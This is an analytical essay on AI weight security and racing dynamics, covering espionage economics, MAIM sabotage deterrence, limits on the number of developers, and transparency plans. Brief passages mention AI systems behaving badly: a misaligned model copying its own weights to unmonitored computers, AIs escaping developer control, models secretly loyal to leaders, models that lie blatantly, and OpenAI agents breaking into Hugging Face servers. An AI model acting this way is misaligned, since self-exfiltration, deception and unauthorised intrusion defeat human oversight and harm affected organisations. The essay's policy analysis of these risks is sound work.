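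Glitz and Meyersson estimated that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, put the returns at roughly 10 billion euros a year. That estimate is not very stable, since a 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit in 1988 at 4.6 billion euros, less than half as much.

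In the working paper, Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether espionage was the cause. Stolen information did not help explain productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had no access to it. Separate estimates based on informants already in place in 1970 and on informants who stopped reporting both showed larger effects than the main method.

The racing argument depends more on how theft affected each side's own research. East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which fits the idea that a follower who can steal does less research of its own. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. This result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance on the stricter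 of the working paper's two statistical tests.

Glitz and Meyersson then simulated an East Germany without spies. The simulated country did more of its own research, but this made up for only about a quarter of the productivity it lost. In computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, the extra research made up for about a fifth. If Y also made up for about a quarter of its loss, security that would otherwise delay it by 18 months would still delay it by more than 13.

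That is a rough guide at best. It comes from the working paper, whose estimates later changed, and it relies on patents as a measure of research. East Germany also had little money to spare, while China could probably do much more to replace what it could no longer steal. A follower close behind the leader might also react more strongly. Espionage helped East Germany most in the industries where its technology was closest to the West's, presumably because its engineers there understood what they were given. Those industries therefore had the most to lose from better Western security.

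The working paper found no effect of East German espionage on West German patents or productivity, and the victims seem to have gone on investing in R&D much as before. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a commentary from an American technology think tank, nonetheless cites the case as evidence that espionage disrupts the returns to R&D, and it recommends spending on cybersecurity to protect them.

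Glitz and Meyersson had expected this because the two Germanies sold to largely separate markets, so the thief could not take many of the victim's customers. The same reasoning might explain why investors pay for AI models that a foreign state could steal. It would not hold if the thief could sell in the same market, and Glitz and Meyersson accepted that espionage might then slow the victim's productivity growth. A Chinese company that used stolen weights to offer a cheaper service worldwide could therefore deter American investors, and security that prevented this would bring back some of their money.

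East Germany also responded to the tightening Western embargo of the 1980s by relying more on espionage, and its flow of stolen information peaked at 15,658 items in 1988. A rival may likewise spend more on breaking into a better-protected AI lab. The chance of theft would then fall by less than if the rival had not responded, so the lab's security would add less to the value of winning the race and give the lab less time for careful development.

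## The case that rivals who can steal from each other have less reason to race

A country that steals a rival's model also learns how good that model is. The forum writer habryka thinks this knowledge does more to prevent racing than the smaller prize for winning does. He was replying to someone who feared that a theft would leave several groups rushing toward superhuman AI, and he suspected that a theft would make them race less. He thinks a country has more reason to race when it can't check whether its rival has a decisive model, and that the best outcome may be for the major powers to have access to each other's models. He was unsure about this, and said he didn't know whether protecting models from theft made races better or worse.

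There is a similar argument about sabotage. If each country can wreck the other's AI projects, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so neither has much reason to begin one.

### Fear of what a rival is hiding

In habryka's example, two rivals have equally good AI systems, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be a disaster, both will invest more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing more and raises its own investment again, though neither wanted to. If they could examine each other's systems, both would see that they were equally matched. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a formal model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities likewise make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace.

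habryka also made a version of the prize argument, that a developer has less reason to sprint if its opponents can catch up almost immediately.

The ability to steal a model reassures the follower only if it succeeds, while the leader is deterred from racing ahead only if it expects a theft. If the follower steals in secret, the leader may carry on as though its model were safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Spies may have stolen some unnoticed, but a leader who relies on the public record has little reason to expect theft to erase its lead. The leader also learns nothing about the follower from having its own model stolen, so each side has to steal from the other before both can relax.

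### Access without a copy

One commenter suggested that rivals could get the reassurance without theft if each lab gave the others limited access to its model through an API, an interface that lets outsiders send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the lab's servers. habryka agreed that this would bring much of the same benefit if the outsiders could be sure that the API reached the lab's strongest model and that the lab had not weakened it to deceive them. He thought this would be really hard to establish.

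The reply was that a good enough check should be possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide one anyway. Someone else pointed to OpenMined, an organisation that works on tools for outside access. habryka suspected that a lab could hardly convince outsiders without leaking information, but said he might be wrong. Access broad enough to judge a model properly would also make distillation easier.

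In habryka's view, API access would provide only part of the benefit of theft, because others still couldn't copy the leader's model. He rated the missing part lower, so by his ranking, a lab that kept its weights secure and could prove what its best model can do would provide most of what he wanted. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can build such a proof.

Another commenter thought labs would eventually get extreme security, and that theLoss or benefit depended on when. In this commenter's scenario, a lab with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, for commercial reasons and despite the risk of theft. China steals the model, and the American government then locks down the lab. America's later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster, so America races to stay ahead. If strong security had been ready earlier, America would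 have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

The commenter also doubted that an unprepared lab would have to pause while it installed the security, and thought a pause would be more useful later anyway, once the lab had AI powerful enough to transform the world.

In this scenario, China has a stolen research tool but can no longer see what America builds next, which may be worse than either lasting security or lasting vulnerability. habryka doubted that a lockdown would work at all. He thought attackers had such an advantage that anything needing an internet connection or accessible to thousands of people would be hard to protect from a state. If he is right, rivals will still be able to steal from each other whatever the labs do. Money spent on keeping states out would be wasted, but would do little to cause a race unless governments believed the security worked.

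### Counting models and counting warheads

When a commenter asked why seeing a rival's decisive model should calm anyone, habryka compared it to counting nuclear weapons. A country that knows how many warheads its opponent has doesn't need to build extra ones to guard against an underestimate.

The commenter replied that stealing a model to examine it also gives you the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give you any. A copied model could also do much of the research for its successor, while a warhead is little help in building the next one. The commenter added that habryka was assuming rivals' guesses about each other are right on average, and expected companies to underestimate how close their competitors were to superintelligence, just as they underestimate how close they are themselves.

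habryka was not sure that giving both sides the same weapons would make a race worse. He thought it depended on how much each side feared losing, wanted to win and feared the race itself. He also expected chips to matter more than weights, so a copied model would not make the thief an equal. But he accepted that a model's ability to do research was an important argument against letting it spread. As for the guesses, he agreed that countries were underestimating AI at the time, but said they might later overreact, as they had with COVID.

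The commenter then pointed out that a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from having more, however many its rival has. A country that copies a frightening model still has a reason to keep going, because if it doesn't use the model to build a better one, its rival may do so and gain a huge advantage. habryka called this a good point. The point weakens the comparison considerably, because two rivals who can see each other's models perfectly may both still want the next one.

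If rivals underestimate each other, access could even start a race. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader is well ahead, and that this is the right figure given what it knows. If 30% is enough to make it race, examining the leader's model will stop it in seven cases out of ten. If it would race only at 50% or more, it would not have raced without looking, and examining the model will start it racing in three cases out of ten. Access therefore helps most when the rivals are nervous and roughly level. Unlike API access, a stolen copy also narrows the gap it reveals, provided the follower has the chips to use it.

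Models are also harder to compare than weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments might therefore disagree about how an AI system affects the balance of power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

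The argument starts from what a country might do if it alone had superintelligence. It could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would be in danger if it lost control of the AI. So they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A country that expected this would have little reason to start the project.

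MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance, not all AI development. The main example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A state worried about a rival's project could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks, then threaten strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Starting with milder measures gives the rival a chance to back down.

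Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, gave several reasons why states could carry out these threats today. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for those chips are fragile, and most labs have lax security. Fixing all this would take time and effort that a lab needs to stay competitive.

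MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished, rather than on retaliating after an attack as MAD does. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can tell who carried it out, because the developer loses its project either way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it, and that it is not calling for attacks. To make the situation more stable, it recommends that states tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, agree to inspections, and avoid hardening their AI sites against sabotage.

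Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still want to keep model weights from terrorists. Terrorists have no large data centres to lose, so the threat of sabotage can't deter them, and a stolen model might help them make biological weapons. habryka was less worried about small groups, because he thought they would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power to do anything dangerous with a stolen model. Another commenter objected that a group seeking help with a weapon might need very little computing power.

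In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call security that would keep out a superpower "implausible". SL3 on RAND's scale might therefore give them much of what they want, since it should keep out terrorists but not China.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

Suppose a bid for dominance uses resources worth 10 and wins a prize worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage stopped half of all bids, the average net gain from a bid would still be 40, and if it stopped 80%, the gain would be 10. Sabotage would have to stop more than 90% of bids to make attempting one a loss on average, and a larger prize would raise that threshold.

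*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage could be so reliable. Developers who notice interference can return to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In two war games about superintelligence, which the analysis acknowledges is a small sample, players representing America and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace.

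A state could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening targets unrelated to AI. If a failed bid also brought the bidder 20 in damage to those targets, sabotage would need to succeed only 75% of the time. But MIRI thinks such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Delay might be enough for people who mainly want more time for safety work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney estimated a roughly 25% chance that MAIM would delay American AI by at least six months. He multiplied three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks causing that much delay, and a 60% chance that America would then back down rather than risk a world war.

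Six months of delay caused by sabotage is still worth less than a six-month pause the developer chooses. A sabotaged lab must make repairs, and it may cut its safety work to make up the lost time.

### What would trigger an attack

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that America could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none would give China a clear reason to act. They call this the "salami slicing" problem.

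Hendrycks and Khoja answered that fully automated AI research is a clear enough red line, meaning a threshold that would provoke sabotage. MIRI thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw it, because a state might have very little time between noticing that research had become fully automated and facing a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections leave months to years between automated research and superintelligence. An earlier line is hard to draw because AI abilities tend to advance together. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will probably also get better at AI research, and even its developers can't predict by how much.

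They also denied that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. If a state misjudged the line and crossed it, rivals would warn it with mild sabotage.

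This example is only partly convincing, because a country that takes down a power grid knows it has done something drastic, while a lab whose AI does slightly more of the research each month may never make a decision that looks like a provocation. A vague line therefore gives the lab less guidance.

Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes the difficulty of doing this its main objection. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks, but said any race to superintelligence carries that danger. They would start with ordinary espionage and move toward inspections, using the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept them.

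MIRI considers that plan circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it. That requires inspections, which under this plan the state gets only by making the threat. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay some of its benefits.

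Strong lab security makes all of this harder because it keeps out the spies who could tell a rival whether the lab had crossed a line.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Sabotage could itself start a war. Wildeford and Delaney noted that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear response. A threat to strike data centres with missiles would be even less believable, since most people regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity.

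*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also says it is hard to imagine either America or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, particularly while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But it argues that they might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, much as America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Seeing into a rival's lab could therefore provoke an attack as well as prevent one.

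Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubted that even a believable threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. A state that halted its AI programme would lose about as much as if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would still do some good. The state would have to spend money on protecting its sites instead of on research, and it might avoid some of the riskiest methods because they would be the most likely to provoke an attack.

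The RAND researchers also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat self-defence, because they see the country seeking total dominance as the one upsetting the balance.

Delaney thought reasonable people could disagree about whether MAIM would be desirable even if it worked. It might lead to nuclear war, or to a long joint slowdown and a future that America and China share. Without it, America might race ahead and dominate the future alone. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but there would be less reason to accept that risk for someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy or is more afraid of nuclear war.

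### Hidden and hardened sites

A developer could try to escape the threat by moving underground, spreading its training across many places or hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney suggested that America might do all three and also promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacked its AI projects. They called the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on MAIM without firm agreement about red lines. It would also leave open an outright American victory, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

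Hendrycks and Khoja replied that hardening would be slow and expensive, and that rivals would notice. A state that ignored demands for talks and fortified its project would confirm its rivals' fears, which could justify stronger action against it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that a state could threaten any attempt to build a large underground data centre, and that states might agree to keep their chips in a few large, unprotected sites.

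*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise treats vulnerability as something states can adjust. A stable arrangement requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to disrupt it, and states could deliberately make both easier. Nuclear policy offers a precedent. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), America designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to be able to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

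Protecting AI projects against sabotage but not against missiles could be more dangerous than not protecting them at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney wrote that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue level 5 security, because rivals need to be able to see into AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. He would also put data centres far from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

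His advice works only if both sides follow it. If America left its labs open to attack while China hid and fortified its own, only America would be vulnerable. Defences weak enough to let a Chinese cyberattack succeed could also let China steal the model weights.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI systems, takes the opposite approach. It proposes that America deter both theft and sabotage by committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. Under that policy, America would protect its labs and discourage attacks on them without giving up any of its security to reassure a rival.

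### A project can be safe from theft and open to sabotage

The commenter who defended MAIM described theft as arguably a kind of maiming, because theft and sabotage can both shrink a lead. But theft does this by speeding up the follower, while sabotage slows down the leader. In the earlier example of developer X and its rival Y, sabotage would have to delay X by 18 months to shrink the lead as much as theft does.

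| What Y does | X reaches superintelligence | Y reaches superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 58 months | 50 months |
| Steals X's agent | 8 months | 40 months | 32 months |
| Delays X by 18 months | 26 months | 58 months | 32 months |

The gap is the same after either the theft or the sabotage, but the sabotage also delays the first superintelligence by 18 months. The theft adds no time unless X responds by slowing down, and X may speed up instead if it sees Y catching up.

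Theft and sabotage also require different defences. A lab could keep its weights in a sealed data centre that no copy leaves, but the building would still need chips and a great deal of electricity, and a rival state could still threaten it. A lab that kept copies of its model in many places would be harder to stop but would have more places to guard against theft. RAND's levels concern theft, so even SL5 would not make a project safe from sabotage.

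Making a lab impossible to steal from would remove the access habryka values, but it would not by itself end the threat of sabotage. In principle, America could secure its model weights, leave its data centres exposed to attack and let inspectors in, which would keep part of the deterrent and some of the reassurance. But many defences against digital theft also stop spies and cyberattacks, so a rival would depend more on inspectors, and on missiles if it stopped trusting the inspectors.

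Theft may also give a country far behind in AI an alternative to violence. Delaney noted that China would have no need to attack American projects if it could keep stealing the latest models and stay close, although its shortage of chips might prevent that. Hendrycks and Khoja worried more about countries such as Russia, whose own AI programmes are weak. They wrote that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work.

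## The case for security as a limit on the number of frontier developers

A race between two developers can become a race between several if others steal the leader's model. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but others could steal one. Better security might keep the number of competitors small and make it easier for them to slow down together. Critics reply that a few developers would then hold too much power, and that the cost of security could keep out careful newcomers.

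### What a thief still needs

A thief avoids paying for staff and infrastructure as well as training, as Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, pointed out in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Running the finished model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The thief would also need things such as the exact architecture and some skill in machine learning, which Nevo dismissed as "fairly small potatoes".

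But half a cent buys only a page or two of text. A contender has to run many copies of the model and then train a better one, which takes far more chips.

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. He thinks a country like Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. The thief would also learn little about how to build the next model, unless the company had trained the stolen one on internal documents. In that case, the thief might get secrets out of the model by asking it. A reader of Banerjee's post doubted that companies put such documents in the training data.

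So a thief without researchers stays near the frontier only until the stolen model is out of date. Nevo thought the theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. To stay near the frontier, the country would have to steal again, and Banerjee notes that the lab might tighten its security after the first theft.

A stolen model that can do research would help far more, but only a thief with enough chips could keep competing. In the earlier example, developer X trains its next agent in four months, and Y, with a fifth of X's computing power, takes 20. By the same arithmetic, a third country with a tenth of X's computing power would take 40 months, and one with a fiftieth would take almost 17 years. Stealing X's agent might make the first country a contender, but not the second.

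### Which thieves become contenders

The table combines these needs with RAND's security levels. RAND has no separate level for small states, so the entries for them are guesses.

| Thief | What it gains | What it still lacks | Security that should keep it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | A tool for hacking or fraud, or a file to sell | Chips and researchers | SL3 |
| Small state with few chips | A strong model for its own use | Chips and most of the researchers | Probably SL3 or SL4 |
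| Company with many chips but no frontier model | A place in the race | Methods and experienced researchers | SL3 |
| Rich state with many chips but no frontier model | A place in the race | Methods and experienced researchers | Probably SL4 |
| Major power already in the race | A smaller gap | Perhaps chips | SL5 |

Security works best against criminal groups, which would not have become contenders anyway. China would gain the most from a theft, but it is already in the race, so stealing a model would bring it closer to the leader without adding a contender. The argument that security limits the number of developers therefore depends mainly on companies and states that have the chips but not the model, and it is unclear how many exist.

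Keeping out criminals could still matter, because they might pass the model on. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million for it, though he is unsure it would be worth that much. Activists who believe AI should be free to everyone might publish it. Either way, one theft by a group with no chips could create several contenders.

A major power has advantages besides money that make it harder to keep out. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report software flaws to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. States can also recruit insiders. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside the two companies. NDTV reported no particular case, and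 Coxon's stated concern was that the labs do little vetting, so his estimate is at most an informed guess.

Not all developers have even the lower levels of protection. Some have publicly committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that others have made no public commitments on security.

### Why fewer developers might race less

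Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper on uses of AI that could help humanity survive, argues that strong security could stop powerful models from spreading and so make it easier to agree not to race. It doesn't explain why, but one reason is that a deal with fewer parties is easier to negotiate and check.

Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake, whether or not they are racing. A commenter on Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's essay *Should there be just one western AGI project* compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs. The commenter thought it was easier to destroy humanity than to protect it, so a single bad draw could be catastrophic even if someone else had drawn a good ball three months earlier.

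The next table gives each developer a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes its control, and assumes that these chances are independent.

| Developers | Pairs that must trust or check each other | Chance that at least one loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 15 | 26% |

If developers all use similar methods, their AIs will tend to fail together, and a sixth developer will add less risk than the table shows. Theft also doesn't always add a draw. A thief who runs an exact copy of a safe model has the same ball the lab drew, and draws a new one only when he retrains the model or uses it to build a successor. On the other hand, racing could raise the 5% itself, though formal models of racing give different results for how much harm an extra competitor does.

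*AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar danger, in which a careful developer builds a safe AGI first but someone else soon builds an unsafe one that the safe AGI can't protect people from. One reason the post gives for expecting this is that small teams have often reproduced the leading labs' results with far fewer resources. Securing the labs' weights would not stop such a team.

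Developers may also worry about unknown contenders. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. They broke into more than 200 of them and had about 14 months of access before anyone noticed. If America and China agreed to pause, each might wonder whether a third party had copied a model the year before and was still developing it in secret. Good security would make such a theft less likely. The fear would be greatest if a stolen model could be improved with few chips, since a large data centre is hard to hide.

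The unknown contender could be an AI. Banerjee's list of possible thieves includes a misaligned model that copies its own weights to unmonitored computers. Defences against human thieves could also make this harder.

### One Western project or several

The most drastic way to reduce the number of developers is to merge them. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers what would happen if the US government merged the Western AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one.

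A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, could spend more on each, and would probably get the best protection the government has. However, some routes of attack depend on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of projects. In the comments, one author gave the example of the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with a single crash programme employing 1,000.

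A merger would also give China more reason to attack, and it might attack earlier, before the new project had its defences in place. Hadshar and Davidson could not say whether this would outweigh the better security and make theft more likely. They expected a merger to reduce the number of actors able to steal a model. But China is among the most capable of those actors and has the strongest motive, so they thought a merger was more likely to keep models from other actors than from China.

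One commenter objected that better security makes theft harder for China too, and so should make it less eager to try. An author agreed that this would hold if nothing else changed, but gave three reasons why China would be harder to deter than others: it is better at hacking, so the same obstacle deters it less; it wanted the weights more to begin with; and a merger might convince it that it could no longer reach AGI first without stealing. The first two reasons apply even without a merger, so any general improvement in security is likely to stop weaker thieves before it stops China.

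Hadshar and Davidson accepted that America would have less incentive to race if China could very easily steal its models, but thought the harm from spreading dangerous models would outweigh this benefit. On balance, they expected that making theft harder would reduce racing because America would feel safer, though they called this a complicated empirical question.

### Whether several projects can be secure

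Several readers thought the essay was too optimistic about the security of separate projects. One argued that they would be only as secure as the weakest of them. In another reader's made-up example, hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into one central project, but only a 33% chance against each of three separate projects because they have to divide their efforts. They would still have a 70% chance of getting at least one model. For three projects to be as safe as the single one, the chance of breaking into each would have to fall to about 20%.

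This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all three labs relied on the same faulty software, as the victims of the SolarWinds hack did, the chance of losing at least one model would be lower, but the hackers would be more likely to get all three.

An author replied to the reader worried about the weakest project that the important question was whether each project was secure enough, not whether one would be more secure than several. The author expected the American government to be able to provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to two to five projects.

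The same reader thought that more projects would mean more people who could leak secrets or turn out to be spies. But that depends on how many people each project trusts with its weights. Nevo gave the example of a lab that lets 50 employees read them. Even if the lab could be 98% confident in each person, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them leaked the weights. With five employees, the chance falls to 10%. Three labs with five each would have a 26% chance of at least one leak, still much lower than for one lab with 50.

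### What a smaller field would lose

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose misconduct. Its leaders might find it easier to make the AI secretly loyal to themselves and use it to seize control of the country. They would also be under less pressure to sell their best systems, so everyone else would have weaker tools.

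One reader thought people could wait a few years for the benefits of AI. An author answered that the worry was the imbalance of power in the meantime, which could have lasting effects.

Ordinary lab security would concentrate power much less than a merger, since existing competitors would remain. Hadshar and Davidson also suggested ways to limit a leader's power without letting anyone steal its best model. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good, or sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. This would let more developers stay near the frontier, but the government would choose which ones.

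Competition can also encourage safety. Developers have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Davidson argued in the comments that one responsible lab could change the whole situation by solving alignment and sharing the solution, by producing strong evidence that ordinary training creates power-seeking AI, or by showing that a commercially successful lab can also be safe.

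If each project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, independently of the others, then with five projects there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single success can protect everyone, but much worse if a single failure can destroy everyone. Davidson thought success would count for more over the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

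The reader who had proposed the urn was doubtful. This reader put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe at 75% if a lab solved alignment and shared the solution, 30% for the evidence, and 20% for the example of good practice. Sharing a solution would also mean giving competitors valuable secrets, which companies were not doing.

Later experience made both of them less hopeful about competition on safety. The reader pointed out that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that customers, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumers. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

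The essay he co-authored put the risk from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain its emphasis on the risk of a coup. Someone who thinks misalignment is far more likely has more reason to prefer a single project, if that project would be careful. Another reader doubted that it would be careful, and expected the Trump administration to put someone in charge who did not care about the dangers.

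### Who can afford to be secure

Security can also limit the number of developers by making it too expensive to become one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the first two levels of security for algorithmic secrets place little burden on a company, and that the third is probably achievable within a normal corporate structure. The fourth and fifth may require rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards and separate supply chains. Some of this may be impossible without the government's help.

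Many of these costs would be nearly as high for a small lab as for a large one. If top-level security cost $500 million a year, it would take 2.5% of a $20 billion budget but half of a $1 billion budget. A rule requiring that level of security could therefore leave only the largest companies developing frontier models, even if nobody tried to steal from the others.

That would reduce safety if the smaller developers were more careful. Anthropic, which presents itself as more cautious than its competitors, could not have complied with such a rule when it had only two part-time security staff. But small developers aren't always careful, and a developer that can't protect a dangerous model may not be a safe place to build it.

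A rule could reduce the problem by requiring strong security only for models worth stealing. Small labs could then work on weaker models without it, but they would face the full cost just as they reached the frontier. Hadshar and Davidson thought the government might pay for the security of several projects, or that research might make security cheaper. If the government paid for only some projects, it would also be choosing which companies could compete.

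### Models that nobody needs to steal

Security can't limit the number of developers much if companies publish the weights of models that are nearly as good as the secured ones. Anyone with enough chips can download one of these open-weight models and build on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which by Moonshot's own account trails the best American models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks.

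Someone who steals the best secret model gains only its lead over the best free one, which may be just months. Banerjee thinks this makes stolen weights much less valuable, except when the stolen model is unreleased and can greatly speed up research. Security may therefore do little to limit the number of developers until labs have models like that, and a great deal afterward.

Distillation also lets a company approach the frontier without breaking into a lab. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using it on a large scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The field is already crowded, and preventing theft would not remove the companies in it. NDTV cites a count by Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese AI companies launched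 16 models that month.

A government that wanted very few contenders would also have to restrict the release of open-weight models, which many American companies oppose. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that defenders need them to find and fix weaknesses. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed ones blocked the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. An American ban would not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model in China.

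## The case for securing weights while publishing the research

A country could secure its AI companies' model weights and make the companies publish almost everything else. The fullest plan for this is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his team released in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, that America and China agree to slow down together and that outsiders be able to watch how every leading company trains its models. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

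*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) took up a question people were already asking, which was what parts of AI research should be open and what parts closed. Aschenbrenner would close nearly everything. Kokotajlo's team would keep rivals from copying a model but still let them see what it can do, which habryka considers the most valuable part of theft.

### Why methods are harder to keep

Weights are easier to contain than methods, which researchers can memorise and take with them. Kokotajlo's team thinks that keeping methods from a capable state would require researchers to live inside a secure data centre and send nothing out. Everyone else would have to trust the auditors who lived there with the researchers.

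The team compared four arrangements and guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of them.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and methods | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both countries, and researchers going home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing except finished models | 14% |
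| A ban on large-scale AI research | No new methods exist to leak | Not applicable |

If the companies make a year's worth of improvements to their methods, then on these guesses a secret project elsewhere would get about eight months' worth under total transparency, five and a half under filtered transparency, and less than two under algorithmic security. So once researchers can go home at night, moving from filtered to total transparency would give the secret project only about another two and a half months' worth. The team admits that it has no expertise in security and would like people who do to make their own forecasts.

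The team also thinks stolen weights are easier to abuse than published methods. Removing a finished model's safeguards takes little computing power, but someone who has only the code must first train a model, which takes far more. The team doesn't think a leak of weights would necessarily be fatal, but it expects that protecting them will become necessary once AI systems match the best human experts.

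Its main proposal for dealing with leaking methods is that regulators limit algorithmic progress, so that there are fewer new methods to leak and most improvement comes from larger training runs. This would make progress easier to control, because inspectors can count chips but can't undo a discovery.

### What may leave the data centre

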